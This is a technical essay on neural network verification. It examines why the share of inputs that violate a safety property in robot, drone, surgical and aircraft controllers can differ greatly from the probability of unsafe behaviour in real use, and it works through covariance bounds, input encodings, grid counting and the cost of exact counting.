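# Estimating the probability of unsafe behaviour from the share of inputs that violate a safety property

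## What the estimate is and what it assumes

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves, for example that a network steering a robot will never turn it towards a nearby wall. Some verification tools also report the percentage of possible inputs for which the network breaks the rule. A group at the University of Verona named this percentage the violation rate in 2020, and in several later papers the group interpreted it as the probability of an unsafe action, or as an upper bound on that probability. The violation rate equals the probability if all inputs in the measured region are equally likely. But robots, aircraft and surgical instruments meet some situations far more often than others, so the true probability can be much higher or lower than the violation rate.

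### Networks, safety properties and verifiers

The networks in question mostly come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a network takes in a list of numbers and computes one value for each available action, and the machine carries out the action with the highest value. In the 2021 paper *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presented a verification tool called ProVe, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli trained a small wheeled robot this way. Its network received eleven distances from a laser scanner and the direction of the target, and computed values for turning left, turning right and going straight on.

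A safety property is a rule that, for every input in a given region, the network's output must (or must not) be of a given kind. The precondition is the part of the rule that defines the region. In an example from the ProVe paper, a drone measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, on a scale where 1 means a metre or more. The precondition covers every input in which the distance on the right is at most 0.07 and the other three distances are larger than that. Within that region, the network's value for "turn left" must exceed its value for "turn right". The violating region is the set of inputs within the precondition for which a network breaks the property.

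A verifier is a program that proves a property for all inputs in a region or finds an input that breaks it. Testing alone cannot prove the property, because a region of continuous readings contains infinitely many inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verifier earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A counterexample earns the same ten points regardless of how much of the region violates the property.

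A yes or no is enough for a narrow rule that ought to hold without exception. The Verona group wanted to check broad rules, such as never turning left when there is an obstacle close on the left, whatever the other readings. Such a rule covers many situations, and Corsi and colleagues note that trained networks rarely obey it in all of them. An ordinary verifier would therefore return "violated" for almost every candidate network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that, of two networks with the same verdict, one may fail in a small patch around the counterexample and the other in many places across the region.

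A standard benchmark shows the problem at full size. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, consists of 45 networks, and one of the usual test properties fails for 34 of them. A verifier gives no means of ranking those 34. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use this case to argue for counting the violations instead, and they list what a count would be good for: choosing the safest of several models, guiding training, and estimating the probability of error. (Readers who go to the papers should know that the shorthand for the verifier's answer changes. In the counting paper SAT means that a violation exists; in the ProVe paper it means that the property holds.)

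### Violation rate and violation probability

The violation rate is the size of the violating region divided by the size of the precondition region. Size means either volume, which is area when there are two inputs, or the number of points on a grid. In the counting paper, Marzari and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and require that its output never be negative. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, so the violation rate is 87.7%. The safe rate is the share of the precondition region where the property holds. Both rates are hard to compute for larger networks, and the tools do it by splitting the region into smaller and smaller boxes or by sampling.

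Some published violation rates are averages over several properties, which can hide a high rate on one of them. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained a simulated surgical arm to lift fatty tissue off a kidney tumour without leaving a safe workspace. Their safest network has an overall violation rate of 3.07% across eleven properties. It never violates nine of them, but it violates one on 9.4% of that property's region and another on 24.4%. The property with the 24.4% rate covers the side where the spinal column lies.

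The violation probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the violating region. Write R for the precondition region, V for the violating region inside it, and f for the density of the inputs on R. Then

violation rate = size(V) / size(R)

violation probability = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over V.

A uniform distribution gives regions of equal size equal probability, so its density is the constant 1/size(R). Integrating this density over V gives size(V)/size(R), which is the violation rate. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of unsafe behaviour is therefore exactly equal to the violation rate.

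Another line of research defines the problem as finding a probability under an input distribution that the user supplies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, look for the probability that the output is safe when the input follows a given distribution. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do the same for unsafe outputs and for fairness. They treat the Verona count as the special case of a single probability with uniformly distributed inputs. The two lines of work agree on this, but it remains an open question whether the uniform distribution resembles the inputs a network will receive in use.

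The probability of unsafe behaviour depends on the deployment distribution, which is how often each input occurs in actual use. Software engineers call this the operational profile. The density ratio is how many times more likely an input is under the deployment distribution than under the uniform distribution. For a robot, the deployment distribution depends on the building, the sensors and the network itself, since each action helps determine the next reading. For example, a network that has learned to keep the robot away from walls will seldom receive sensor readings taken close to one.

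### A robot with two inputs

Suppose a robot reads two numbers, the distance d to an obstacle and a heading h, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The property forbids any action that would drive the robot into the obstacle, and its precondition covers all readings. The trained network violates the property exactly when d is below 0.2 and h is above 0.5. The precondition region is a square of area 1, and the violating region is a rectangle of area 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the violation rate is 10%.

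As the robot drives around, the probability of a violation depends on its surroundings. This example assumes that h is uniform and independent of d, so half of the readings at any distance have h above 0.5. In open space, large distances are more common, which a density of 2d describes. The probability that d is below 0.2 is then the integral of 2d from 0 to 0.2, which is 0.04. Half of those readings have h above 0.5, so the violation probability is 2%. In a crowded space, small distances are more common. With density 2(1 − d), the probability that d is below 0.2 is 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, and the violation probability is 18%.

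| Surroundings | Density of d | Chance that d is below 0.2 | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances equally likely | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Open space | 2d | 4% | 2% |
| Crowded space | 2(1 − d) | 36% | 18% |

The network and its violation rate are the same in all three rows. Inputs in the violating region have an average density ratio of 0.2 in the open space and 1.8 in the crowded one. An engineer could not tell from the network which of the two applies, and would need to know how often each combination of distance and heading occurs, not just how often each value occurs separately. In the crowded space, the violation probability would be 36% if h were always above 0.5 when an obstacle was near, and zero if it never were, though h could be uniform overall in both cases.

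Ranking networks by their violation rates needs the same assumption. Suppose a second network is safe near obstacles but acts unsafely when d is above 0.85 and h is above 0.5. Its violation rate is 7.5%, so it looks safer than the first. In the open space, however, its violation probability is 13.9%, against 2% for the first network. In the crowded space the second network is safer, with the probabilities at about 1% and 18% respectively.

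The violation rate also depends on the precondition. Someone might reasonably restrict the rule to readings with d below 0.2, reasoning that only near obstacles are dangerous. The first network's violation rate then rises from 10% to 50%, although its behaviour has not changed. Under this narrower rule, 50% is also the correct violation probability in all three surroundings, since h is uniform in each of them at every distance. But this is the probability of a violation *given* that an obstacle is near. The probability per reading is 50% multiplied by the chance of being near an obstacle (4%, 20% or 36%), which the violation rate does not measure.

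The estimate also depends, less obviously, on the scale used for the inputs. If the sensor reported the square of the distance, the limit of 0.2 would become 0.04 and the violation rate would be 2%, again for an unchanged robot. This matches the open-space figure because a distance with density 2d has a uniformly distributed square. "Uniform" therefore always means uniform in some chosen set of units. The choice can be hard to avoid. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole, the official description puts no limit on the cart's speed, and an unlimited range has no uniform distribution. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) states its CartPole properties on a scale from 0 to 1, with the cart's speed between 0.4 and 0.6. The rescaling therefore determines which speeds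 count as equally likely.

### What the Verona group has claimed

The same 2020 paper that introduced the violation rate and the safe rate also gives the most cautious account of them. Corsi and colleagues write that the rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation" in typical execution of a task, because some states within an input region are more likely to appear than others and the rates do not account for this. They proposed the rates for choosing among trained models that earn similar rewards. They also cited the uneven distribution of states as a reason not to rely on simulation, which in their experience gave a very imprecise figure for the safe rate.

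But the sentence continues with the remark that the metric "usually represents an upper or lower bound". Taken literally, this rules nothing out, because any number is either at least or at most the true probability. Perhaps the remark refers to the pair of rates, with the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of violating the property and the safe rate as a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it. If so, it already contains the claim that the group stated explicitly a year later.

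In the 2021 ProVe paper, Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure", and elsewhere an overestimation of the probability that a property fails "in a real execution". They support the claim with two plots for CartPole, one of the states visited over 10,000 episodes and one of the inputs that violate a property, and observe that the violations fall on inputs the cart rarely encounters. If violating inputs are rarer in use than under a uniform distribution, the violation rate does overestimate the probability per input. It is somewhat reasonable to expect them to be rarer, because a network that learns by trial and error gets most of its practice in the states it visits most. But this is an assumption about where the violations lie, and it does not hold for the robot in the crowded space, which has a violation rate of 10% and a probability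 of 18%.

The wording also leaves unclear which event the bound applies to. An execution consists of many inputs, so a bound on the probability of an unsafe action per input does not bound the probability per run. Even in the open space, where 2% of readings lead to an unsafe action, a run of 100 independent readings would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one unsafe action. Successive readings in a real run are not independent, so the true figure would differ. "Failure" could also mean a collision, and a robot may turn the wrong way without hitting anything.

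Pore and colleagues, three of whom wrote the ProVe paper, repeat the claim for the surgical arm, calling the violation rate "an upper bound of the probability to violate the safety properties". They say this right after defining the rate, without an argument in between. Their abstract leaves out the bound and describes a tool that provides "the probability of unsafe configurations". The difference is large in a paper about surgery, because a reader who takes 3.07% as the probability itself expects about three unsafe configurations in a hundred, whereas a reader who takes it as an upper bound expects fewer.

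In their 2023 counting paper, Marzari and colleagues drop the bound and describe the ratio of violations to inputs as "an estimate of the probability of committing an unsafe action". They illustrate this with the toy network, which has a violation rate of 87.7%. If ten inputs are sampled uniformly from the precondition region, they say, eight will violate the property with high probability. This is correct if "eight" means "at least eight", which has a probability of about 89% because the sampling is uniform. In the introduction, however, they ask how likely such misbehaviour is during a standard execution, and suggest that counting is the better way to address that question. Applying the estimate to a standard execution requires the assumption that the 2020 paper had warned about. Marzari and colleagues repeat the claim in their work on safe regions, writing that solving the counting problem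 makes it possible to estimate the probability that a network violates a property.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), both members of the earlier teams, address part of this difficulty in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study networks with a memory, whose action depends on an internal state that summarises what has happened so far. They still equate the relative volume of violating states with the probability of undesired behaviour. But they point out that a uniform sample of internal states includes many that no actual history could produce, and they train a classifier to filter these out. For a robot on a four-by-four grid, uniform sampling gives a violation rate of 23.87%, and the filtered estimate is 1.42%. On an eight-by-eight grid, the figures are 21.24% and 13.37%. The filter removes states that cannot occur,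 but among the rest, a common history still counts for no more than a rare one.

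## What theory says about the gap between share and probability

Let 1_V(x) equal 1 if the network violates the property at input x, and 0 if it does not. The violation rate is the average of 1_V when inputs are uniform, and the violation probability is its average when inputs follow the deployment distribution. The difference between these averages is a covariance. Its sign determines whether the violation rate overestimates or underestimates the violation probability, and its size is bounded.

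### The gap is a covariance

Write r(x) for the density ratio at input x, which is f(x) × size(R). Weighting every input by r turns an average over uniform inputs into an average over the inputs that occur in use. With E for the average under the uniform distribution,

violation probability = E[r × 1_V].

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the average of r is 1, because f is a probability density and integrates to 1, and the average of 1_V is the violation rate. Hence

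violation probability = violation rate + Cov(r, 1_V).

The covariance is positive if violating inputs are, on average, more common in use than under the uniform distribution, and negative if they are rarer. For the two-input robot, it is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 in the crowded space and 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 in the open space.

Survey statisticians use the same identity to describe unrepresentative data. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) considers a large data set that covers only part of a population, such as the holders of a certain credit card. The error of the data set's average equals the covariance between being in the data set and the outcome of interest, divided by the fraction of the population covered. The two formulas coincide if the population is the grid points of the precondition region and the data set is the points that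 occur in use, all equally often, because the indicator of being in the data set divided by the fraction covered is then the density ratio. The statistician knows the data set's average and wants the population's, whereas someone with a violation rate knows the population average and wants the average over the points that occur in use.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives the identity in a form due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which replaces the covariance by a correlation. For the violation rate it becomes

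gap = correlation of r and 1_V × standard deviation of r × √(rate × (1 − rate)).

In the crowded space this is 0.46 × 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.08. In a properly randomised survey, random sampling keeps the correlation tiny, of the order of one over the square root of the population size. A robot's readings aren't drawn at random from the precondition region, so the correlation here need not be small. Meng's warning about large data sets, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", applies fairly well, because computing the violation rate on a finer grid removes error from the rate but doesn't change the covariance.

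Uniform inputs make the covariance zero because the density ratio is 1 everywhere, but other inputs can also make it zero. Suppose the robot spends 20% of its time with the distance d below 0.2 and the other 80% with d above 0.9, while the heading h is still uniform and independent of d. The first network's violation probability is then exactly 10%, equal to its violation rate, even though the inputs are far from uniform. This agreement is a coincidence specific to that network. The second network from the earlier example, which is unsafe when d is above 0.85 and h is above 0.5, has a violation rate of 7.5% but a violation probability of 40% in the same surroundings.

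The rate equals the probability of unsafe behaviour for every network only when inputs are uniformly distributed. Under any other distribution, some region has a density ratio above 1, and a network that violates the property exactly in that region has a probability of unsafe behaviour higher than its rate.

### When the violation rate is an upper bound

The violation rate is an upper bound on the probability exactly when the covariance is zero or negative, which means that the average density ratio over the violating region is at most 1. The CartPole plots that Corsi and colleagues offer in support of the upper bound suggest a negative covariance for one property of one task, but the condition fails in the crowded space.

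Practice on common inputs gives some reason to expect a negative covariance, but training can also make it positive. Corsi and colleagues (2020) found that a navigation network's safe rate fell late in training, around epoch 25,000, while the robot kept reaching its targets. They attributed this to the robot learning shorter paths closer to obstacles. Such a robot violates the safety property on more of the region and also spends more of its time near obstacles. If the new violations lie along its preferred paths, the covariance is positive.

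The worst case is a machine that gets stuck on a violating input. Its violation probability is then 1, however small the violating region. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (February 2026), describes something close to this. In a configuration found by formal verification, a robot that normally reached its target kept alternating between actions until someone added an obstacle, which changed its readings. Without the obstacle, the few inputs in the loop would have made up nearly all the readings of a long run. An unsafe action can therefore produce a high density ratio by keeping the machine where it is.

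So with no information about use, a violation rate strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with any violation probability from 0 to 1. A proof that the violating region is empty is different, since the probability is then zero under every distribution on the precondition region. (The proof is needed. A violating region can have zero volume without being empty, and a machine can still come to rest in it.)

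Marzari's thesis states a condition of this kind for one method but not for another. The first method estimates the range of a network's outputs from uniform samples, and Marzari writes that its guarantees assume the samples are independent and "representative of the true input distribution" within the region. A few pages later, the thesis repeats the group's interpretation of the violation rate as the probability of violating a property, using the same toy network as before, but does not state the assumption.

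### How large the gap can be

Some knowledge of the deployment distribution, even if it is rough, limits the gap. Suppose the density ratio never exceeds a number M. Since the violation probability is the violation rate multiplied by the average density ratio over the violating region,

violation probability ≤ M × violation rate.

In the crowded space the ratio is 2(1 − d), which is at most 2, so the bound is 20%. The true value is 18%. In the open space the ratio is 2d, whose maximum M is also 2, so the bound is again 20%, but the true value is 2%. An engineer who knows where the violations are can get a tighter bound by taking the maximum over the violating region only. In the open space the ratio stays below 0.4 wherever d is below 0.2, which lowers the bound to 4%.

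A second bound uses the typical size of the density ratio's deviation from 1 instead of its maximum. The chi-squared divergence of the deployment distribution from the uniform one is the variance of r, which equals the average of r² minus 1. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the standard deviation of 1_V is √(rate × (1 − rate)). Therefore

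gap ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × rate × (1 − rate)),

in either direction. For the crowded space the average of r² is 4/3, so the divergence is 1/3 and the bound on the gap is √(0.333 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.173. The true gap is 0.08.

*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) gives the same inequality for averages of any function under any two distributions, under the name Chapman–Robbins bound. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the chi-squared divergence is the largest value, over all functions, of the squared difference between the two averages divided by the function's variance (*A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch*, 2023).

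That leaves open whether a bound of 0.173 is realistic for this particular violating region. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, derives the exact worst case over all distributions within a given divergence. His formula gives the lowest possible average of a function. Applying it to the negative of 1_V gives the highest possible violation probability, which is

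rate + √(divergence × rate × (1 − rate)), if the divergence is below (1 − rate)/rate,

and 1 if the divergence is at or above that threshold. With a rate of 10% and a divergence of 1/3 the worst case is 27.3%. It occurs when every violating input is 2.73 times as common as under the uniform distribution and every other input 0.81 times as common. The threshold for a 10% rate is 9, and from there on the divergence alone does not exclude a violation probability of 1.

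De Bock also covers total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. In the crowded space it is 0.25. In the worst case, all of that difference falls on violating inputs, so the violation probability is at most the violation rate plus 0.25. The table compares the three bounds for the robot and for a hypothetical network with a violation rate of 1% in the same surroundings.

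| Fact about the crowded space | Highest probability if the rate is 10% | Highest probability if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2 | 20% | 2% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1/3 | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| Total variation distance of 0.25 | 35% | 26% |

The ranking of the bounds can change with the environment. For example, a robot's readings might be uniform except that it spends 1% of its time at a charging station, where its readings stay within 0.01% of the region. The density ratio there is 100, so at a 10% violation rate, M × rate is 1,000%, which is useless as a bound. The chi-squared divergence is 0.98, which gives a bound of 39.7%. The total variation distance is 0.0099, which gives a bound of 11%. This bound is close to the 10% rate because the 1% of time at the station can add at most one percentage point to the probability.

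An engineer who knows the density ratio at every input can estimate the probability of unsafe behaviour without using the bounds. She can sample inputs uniformly, weight each violation by its density ratio and average over all the samples, a method known as importance sampling. The number of samples she needs depends on the same chi-squared divergence. According to *Importance Sampling* (2015), this number grows in proportion to the average of r², and dividing the number of samples taken by that average gives the effective number. For the crowded space, 10,000 uniform samples give an effective number of 7,500.

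### Many inputs

These numbers are mild because the robot has only two inputs. The navigation network of Corsi and colleagues has twelve. Suppose the readings in use are spread uniformly over half the range of each input. They then lie in a box with 1/2¹² = 1/4,096 of the volume of the input space, and the density ratio inside the box is 4,096.

With a violation rate of 5%, M × rate is about 205, which is uninformative as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1. The chi-squared divergence is 4,095, far above De Bock's threshold of 19 for a 5% rate. Both bounds fail because a violating region with 5% of the volume is about 205 times as large as the box, so it could contain the whole box or miss it entirely.

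Meng's form of the identity shows that even a small correlation between the density ratio and the violations can move the violation probability far from the 5% rate. A correlation of 0.0036 doubles the probability from 5% to 10%, one of 0.068 raises it to 100%, and one of −0.0036 reduces it to zero.

Smaller restrictions on each input also compound. If the inputs met in use span 90% of each range, their box has 28% of the full volume, M is 3.5 and the 5% rate gives a bound of 17.7%. The earlier navigation network of Corsi and colleagues had 21 inputs, so using half of each range gives a density ratio of about 2.1 million. Real laser readings fill much less than the box that contains them, because neighbouring beams usually hit the same wall and their distances rise and fall together.

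Importance sampling breaks down for the same reason. Of 10,000 uniform samples in twelve dimensions, only two or three would land in the box. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies growing dimension as one of the ways the sampled distribution can diverge from the desired one. As they diverge, importance sampling needs more samples.

None of this proves that the actual gap is large. If violations were scattered so evenly that about 5% of every such box violated the property, the rate would be about right. But the network was trained only on inputs inside the box, which is a reason to expect fewer violations there than outside, and therefore a rate that is too high. However, violations can lie very close to the inputs that occur in use, as errors of image classifiers often lie close to ordinary images, and a small change in the surroundings would then make them occur in use.

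### Uniform in which units?

The uniform distribution, used so far as a fixed point of comparison, depends on how the engineer encodes the inputs. Squaring the distance, as in the earlier example, lowers the robot's violation rate to 2%, while taking the square root instead raises it to 22.4%. In both cases the engineer adjusts the network to undo the encoding, so that the robot takes the same action as before in every situation.

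| Encoding of the distance | Limit below which the robot is unsafe | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 0.04 | 2% |
| d | 0.2 | 10% |
| 2d − d² | 0.36 | 18% |
| √d | 0.447 | 22.4% |

Taking higher or lower powers of d gives any violation rate between 0 and 50%, and also changing how the heading is encoded makes the remaining rates possible. The violation probability stays the same, because the robot meets the same situations equally often however they are encoded.

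The third row of the table matches the crowded space, where the violation probability is 18%, because 2d − d² is uniformly distributed there, just as d² is in the open space. For any smooth distribution of distances, there is an encoding that makes the violation rate equal to the probability. But finding it requires knowing the deployment distribution, and the violation rate was meant to be usable without that knowledge.

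Philosophers of probability know this problem well. The principle of indifference holds that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally probable. This works for the faces of a die, but Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that it can fail for continuous quantities. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circumference gives 1/3, choosing its distance from the centre uniformly gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint uniformly within the disc gives 1/4. Each method treats all chords as equally likely, but applies the uniform distribution to a different quantity.

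In a 1973 reply to Bertrand, the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's position or size, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. This argument seems unlikely to help with the robot. Distances have no comparable symmetry, because a distance of zero means a collision, and the problem does not imply any particular encoding. However, an engineer can record how often different readings occur in the robot's surroundings, whereas Bertrand's question has no answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

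The scaling of real sensors can make the mismatch more extreme. In the drone example of Corsi and colleagues, every distance of a metre or more gives a reading of 1, so in a large room the three readings away from the obstacle would very often all be exactly 1. A single combination of values has zero volume, so the uniform distribution gives this most common situation a probability of zero. The density ratio at that point is infinite, and so are M and the chi-squared divergence. On a grid with steps of 0.01 the ratio is finite, but the situation still counts as only one of 93³ = 804,357 combinations of the three readings.

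### Counting points on a grid

Using a grid also means choosing where to put the points. Marzari and colleagues argue that replacing continuous inputs with a grid is no limitation in practice, because the grid can be as fine as the machine's decimal precision allows. This is a fair argument for evenly spaced points. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the two-input robot violates its property at 1,000 of 10,201 points, or 9.8%, and finer steps bring the share closer to 10%.

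But the numbers that computers store are unevenly spaced. The common 32-bit format has as many numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1, as many again between 0.125 and 0.25, and so on. About 98% of its numbers between 0 and 1 are below 0.2, and fewer than 1% are above 0.5. If we counted every pair of distance and heading that this format can represent, the robot's violation rate would be about 0.8%.

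The ACAS Xu aircraft networks are compressed versions of a large table, which lists the value of each possible advisory for an unevenly spaced grid of situations. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so that a verifier only has to check a finite list. The original table is not public, so they built their own with HorizontalCAS, an open-source version of the system. Its grid has 32 unevenly spaced distances between 0 and 56,000 feet, 41 evenly spaced values for each of two angles, and four values for the speed of each aircraft, for a total of 860,672 points.

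Property 9, one of the standard test properties, covers intruders at distances between 2,000 and 7,000 feet, within narrow ranges of the two angles. It applies to only 60 of the 860,672 grid points. Dividing 60 by the numbers of angles and speeds within the property's limits shows that five of the grid's 32 distances fall in that range. Those five are 15.6% of the grid's distances, but the range is only 8.9% of the span from 0 to 56,000 feet. A network that broke some rule at every distance in this range and no others would have a violation rate of 15.6% by counting grid points and 8.9% by volume.

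The difference is larger for the property's whole precondition. It contains 0.007% of the grid points but, if the table's ranges are the whole input space, about 0.00013% of the volume, some fifty times less. Most of that factor comes from the intruder's heading. The property allows a range of headings 0.01 radians wide, which is much narrower than the gaps between grid points but happens to contain a grid point.

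Jia and Rinard also report the probability that their networks recommend the same action as the table, which is 96.87% for the smaller network and 98.54% for the larger. They note that this assumes a uniform distribution over the table's entries, so the figures are shares of table entries. The designers of such a table may well place points more densely where the correct advisory changes quickly, but that density need not reflect how often aircraft meet in those positions.

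### From the precondition to a whole run

Even a correct violation probability applies only to inputs within the precondition. The probability per decision is that figure multiplied by the chance that the precondition holds, as the narrower rule for the two-input robot showed. This chance depends on the network. Suppose network A has a violation rate of 5% on inputs with an obstacle nearby, network B has a rate of 10%, and inputs within the precondition are uniformly distributed for both. If A steers the robot close to obstacles in 20% of its decisions and B in 2%, then A breaks the property in 1% of all decisions and B in 0.2%. B is safer by a factor of five despite having twice the violation rate, because the rate doesn't measure how well a network avoids getting close to obstacles.

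Averaging over several properties leaves this factor out. When there are several properties, Corsi and colleagues define the overall violation rate as the plain average of the individual rates, which gives every precondition the same weight. This is reasonable for CartPole, where one property covers a pole that leans far to one side, the other is its mirror image, and the cart probably meets both preconditions about equally often. It is less reasonable for the surgical arm, whose overall rate of 3.07% is the average of nine zeros, 9.4% and 24.4%. Suppose that half of the relevant inputs in an operation concern the side where the spinal column lies, the other half are spread evenly over the other ten properties, and inputs are uniform within each precondition. The violation probability is then 0.5 × 24.4% + 0.05 × 9.4% = 12.7%, about four times the published average. If the arm never approached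 either of the two problem areas, the probability would be zero.

Preconditions can also overlap. In the 2020 navigation task, one property requires a right turn if there are obstacles on the left and in front, and another requires a left turn if there are obstacles on the right and in front. As worded, both apply in a dead end. The robot cannot turn both ways, so every network violates at least one of them there, and an average of the two rates includes these unavoidable violations along with the real mistakes.

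The last step leads from a single decision to a whole run, which is usually what the owner of a robot cares about. Let p be the probability that a decision breaks the property, with the precondition factor included, and T the number of decisions in a run. If decisions are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

With an error rate of p = 0.001 per decision and T = 1,000 decisions per run, the probability that a run contains an unsafe action is 63%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 in under two minutes, so even at this low error rate, most two-minute runs would contain an unsafe action. To keep the probability per run below 1%, p would have to be below about 0.00001.

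Without independence, the expected number of violations is still T × p, or one per run in this example. But the probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one run in a thousand contains only violations, to 100%, if every run contains exactly one. If violations come in bursts of 50, about 2% of runs contain any. Software failures in operation tend to cluster in time, so the formula for independent decisions will often overestimate how many runs contain violations and underestimate how many violations those runs contain.

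## How the share of violating inputs is computed

The precondition region is usually a box, so its volume is easy to calculate, but the violating region can have a very irregular shape. Verification tools measure it by cutting the precondition region into smaller boxes until a verifier can prove that each one is either entirely safe or entirely violating. Random sampling is simpler. It draws inputs uniformly from the precondition region, runs the network on each, and takes the share that violate the property. For violation rates of a few percent, sampling is also much faster than the counting methods of 2023, and more precise than the approximate one. Cutting the region into boxes is worth the extra computation when someone needs a proof that there are no violations, or a map of where they are.

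### Exact counting

The exact method of Marzari and colleagues runs an ordinary verifier twice on each box, once to search for an input that violates the property and once to search for one that satisfies it. A box is safe if it contains no violating input, and entirely violating if it contains no satisfying input. If the verifier finds an input of each kind, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both searches on each half. Finally, it divides the total volume of the violating boxes by the volume of the precondition region.

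The robot with two inputs is unsafe when the distance d is below 0.2 and the heading h is above 0.5. One cut at h = 0.5 separates the inputs into two halves, one of which is entirely safe. In the other half, repeatedly halving the range of d never lands exactly on 0.2. After seven of these cuts, the program has established that the robot is unsafe up to d = 0.195 and safe from d = 0.203, so the violation rate lies between 9.8% and 10.2%. If the program counts points on a grid instead, the cutting ends, because a box eventually shrinks to a single point. Marzari and colleagues use this method to count 8,951 violations among 10,201 points for their toy network.

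The robot is an easy case because the edges of its violating region run parallel to the axes, which leaves only one undecided box at each stage. In most networks the edges slant, and every box that an edge passes through needs further cuts. On a grid with steps of 0.001, a flat slanting edge passes through roughly 1,000 cells with two inputs and roughly a trillion (1,000⁴) with five.

Marzari and colleagues tried the exact method on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs, and did not finish within 24 hours on those with five or ten inputs. It also did not finish within 24 hours on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

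Even the exact figures are slightly imprecise. In later work on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues give exact safe rates for the same three two-input networks. Each network's safe rate and violation rate should add up to 100%, but the sums are between 99.7% and 99.9%, perhaps because some boxes on the edge remain undecided at the finest step.

### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check given a solution, such as whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in #P, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others.

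The proof turns a formula into a network, with a construction that Guy Katz and others published in 2017 for the yes-or-no version. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or", and it is true if every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

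1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. The output is the sum over all clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. If the safety property forbids that output, then every violating input corresponds to one assignment that makes the formula true, and counting one means counting the other. For the single clause "a or b or not c", seven of the eight assignments work, and the network's violation rate is 87.5%.

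The theorem concerns the worst case, so counting the violating inputs of a particular network may still be easy. It also concerns exact counts, and how far the difficulty carries over to estimates depends on how one measures the error. In the paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues note that no fast deterministic algorithm can approximate the count even to within a constant factor, unless P = NP (that is, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm). Such an algorithm would have to distinguish zero violations from one, so it would also answer the yes-or-no question of whether any violation exists.

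If one input in 2¹⁰⁰ violates the property, an estimate of 0% is almost perfectly accurate when error is measured in percentage points, although it gives the wrong answer to the question of whether any input violates the property. Random sampling quickly gives estimates with a small error in percentage points, for any number of inputs. #P-completeness is therefore a good reason not to expect exact counts for large networks, but it does not justify an elaborate method when an error of a percentage point is acceptable.

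### ProVe and interval arithmetic

ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues presented in 2021, replaces the external verifier with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, then x + y lies between 2 and 4. Carrying ranges through the network layer by layer gives a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from inputs in the box. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The calculated output range is −5 to 9, which proves that the output never exceeds 10 but does not show whether it always stays below 5.

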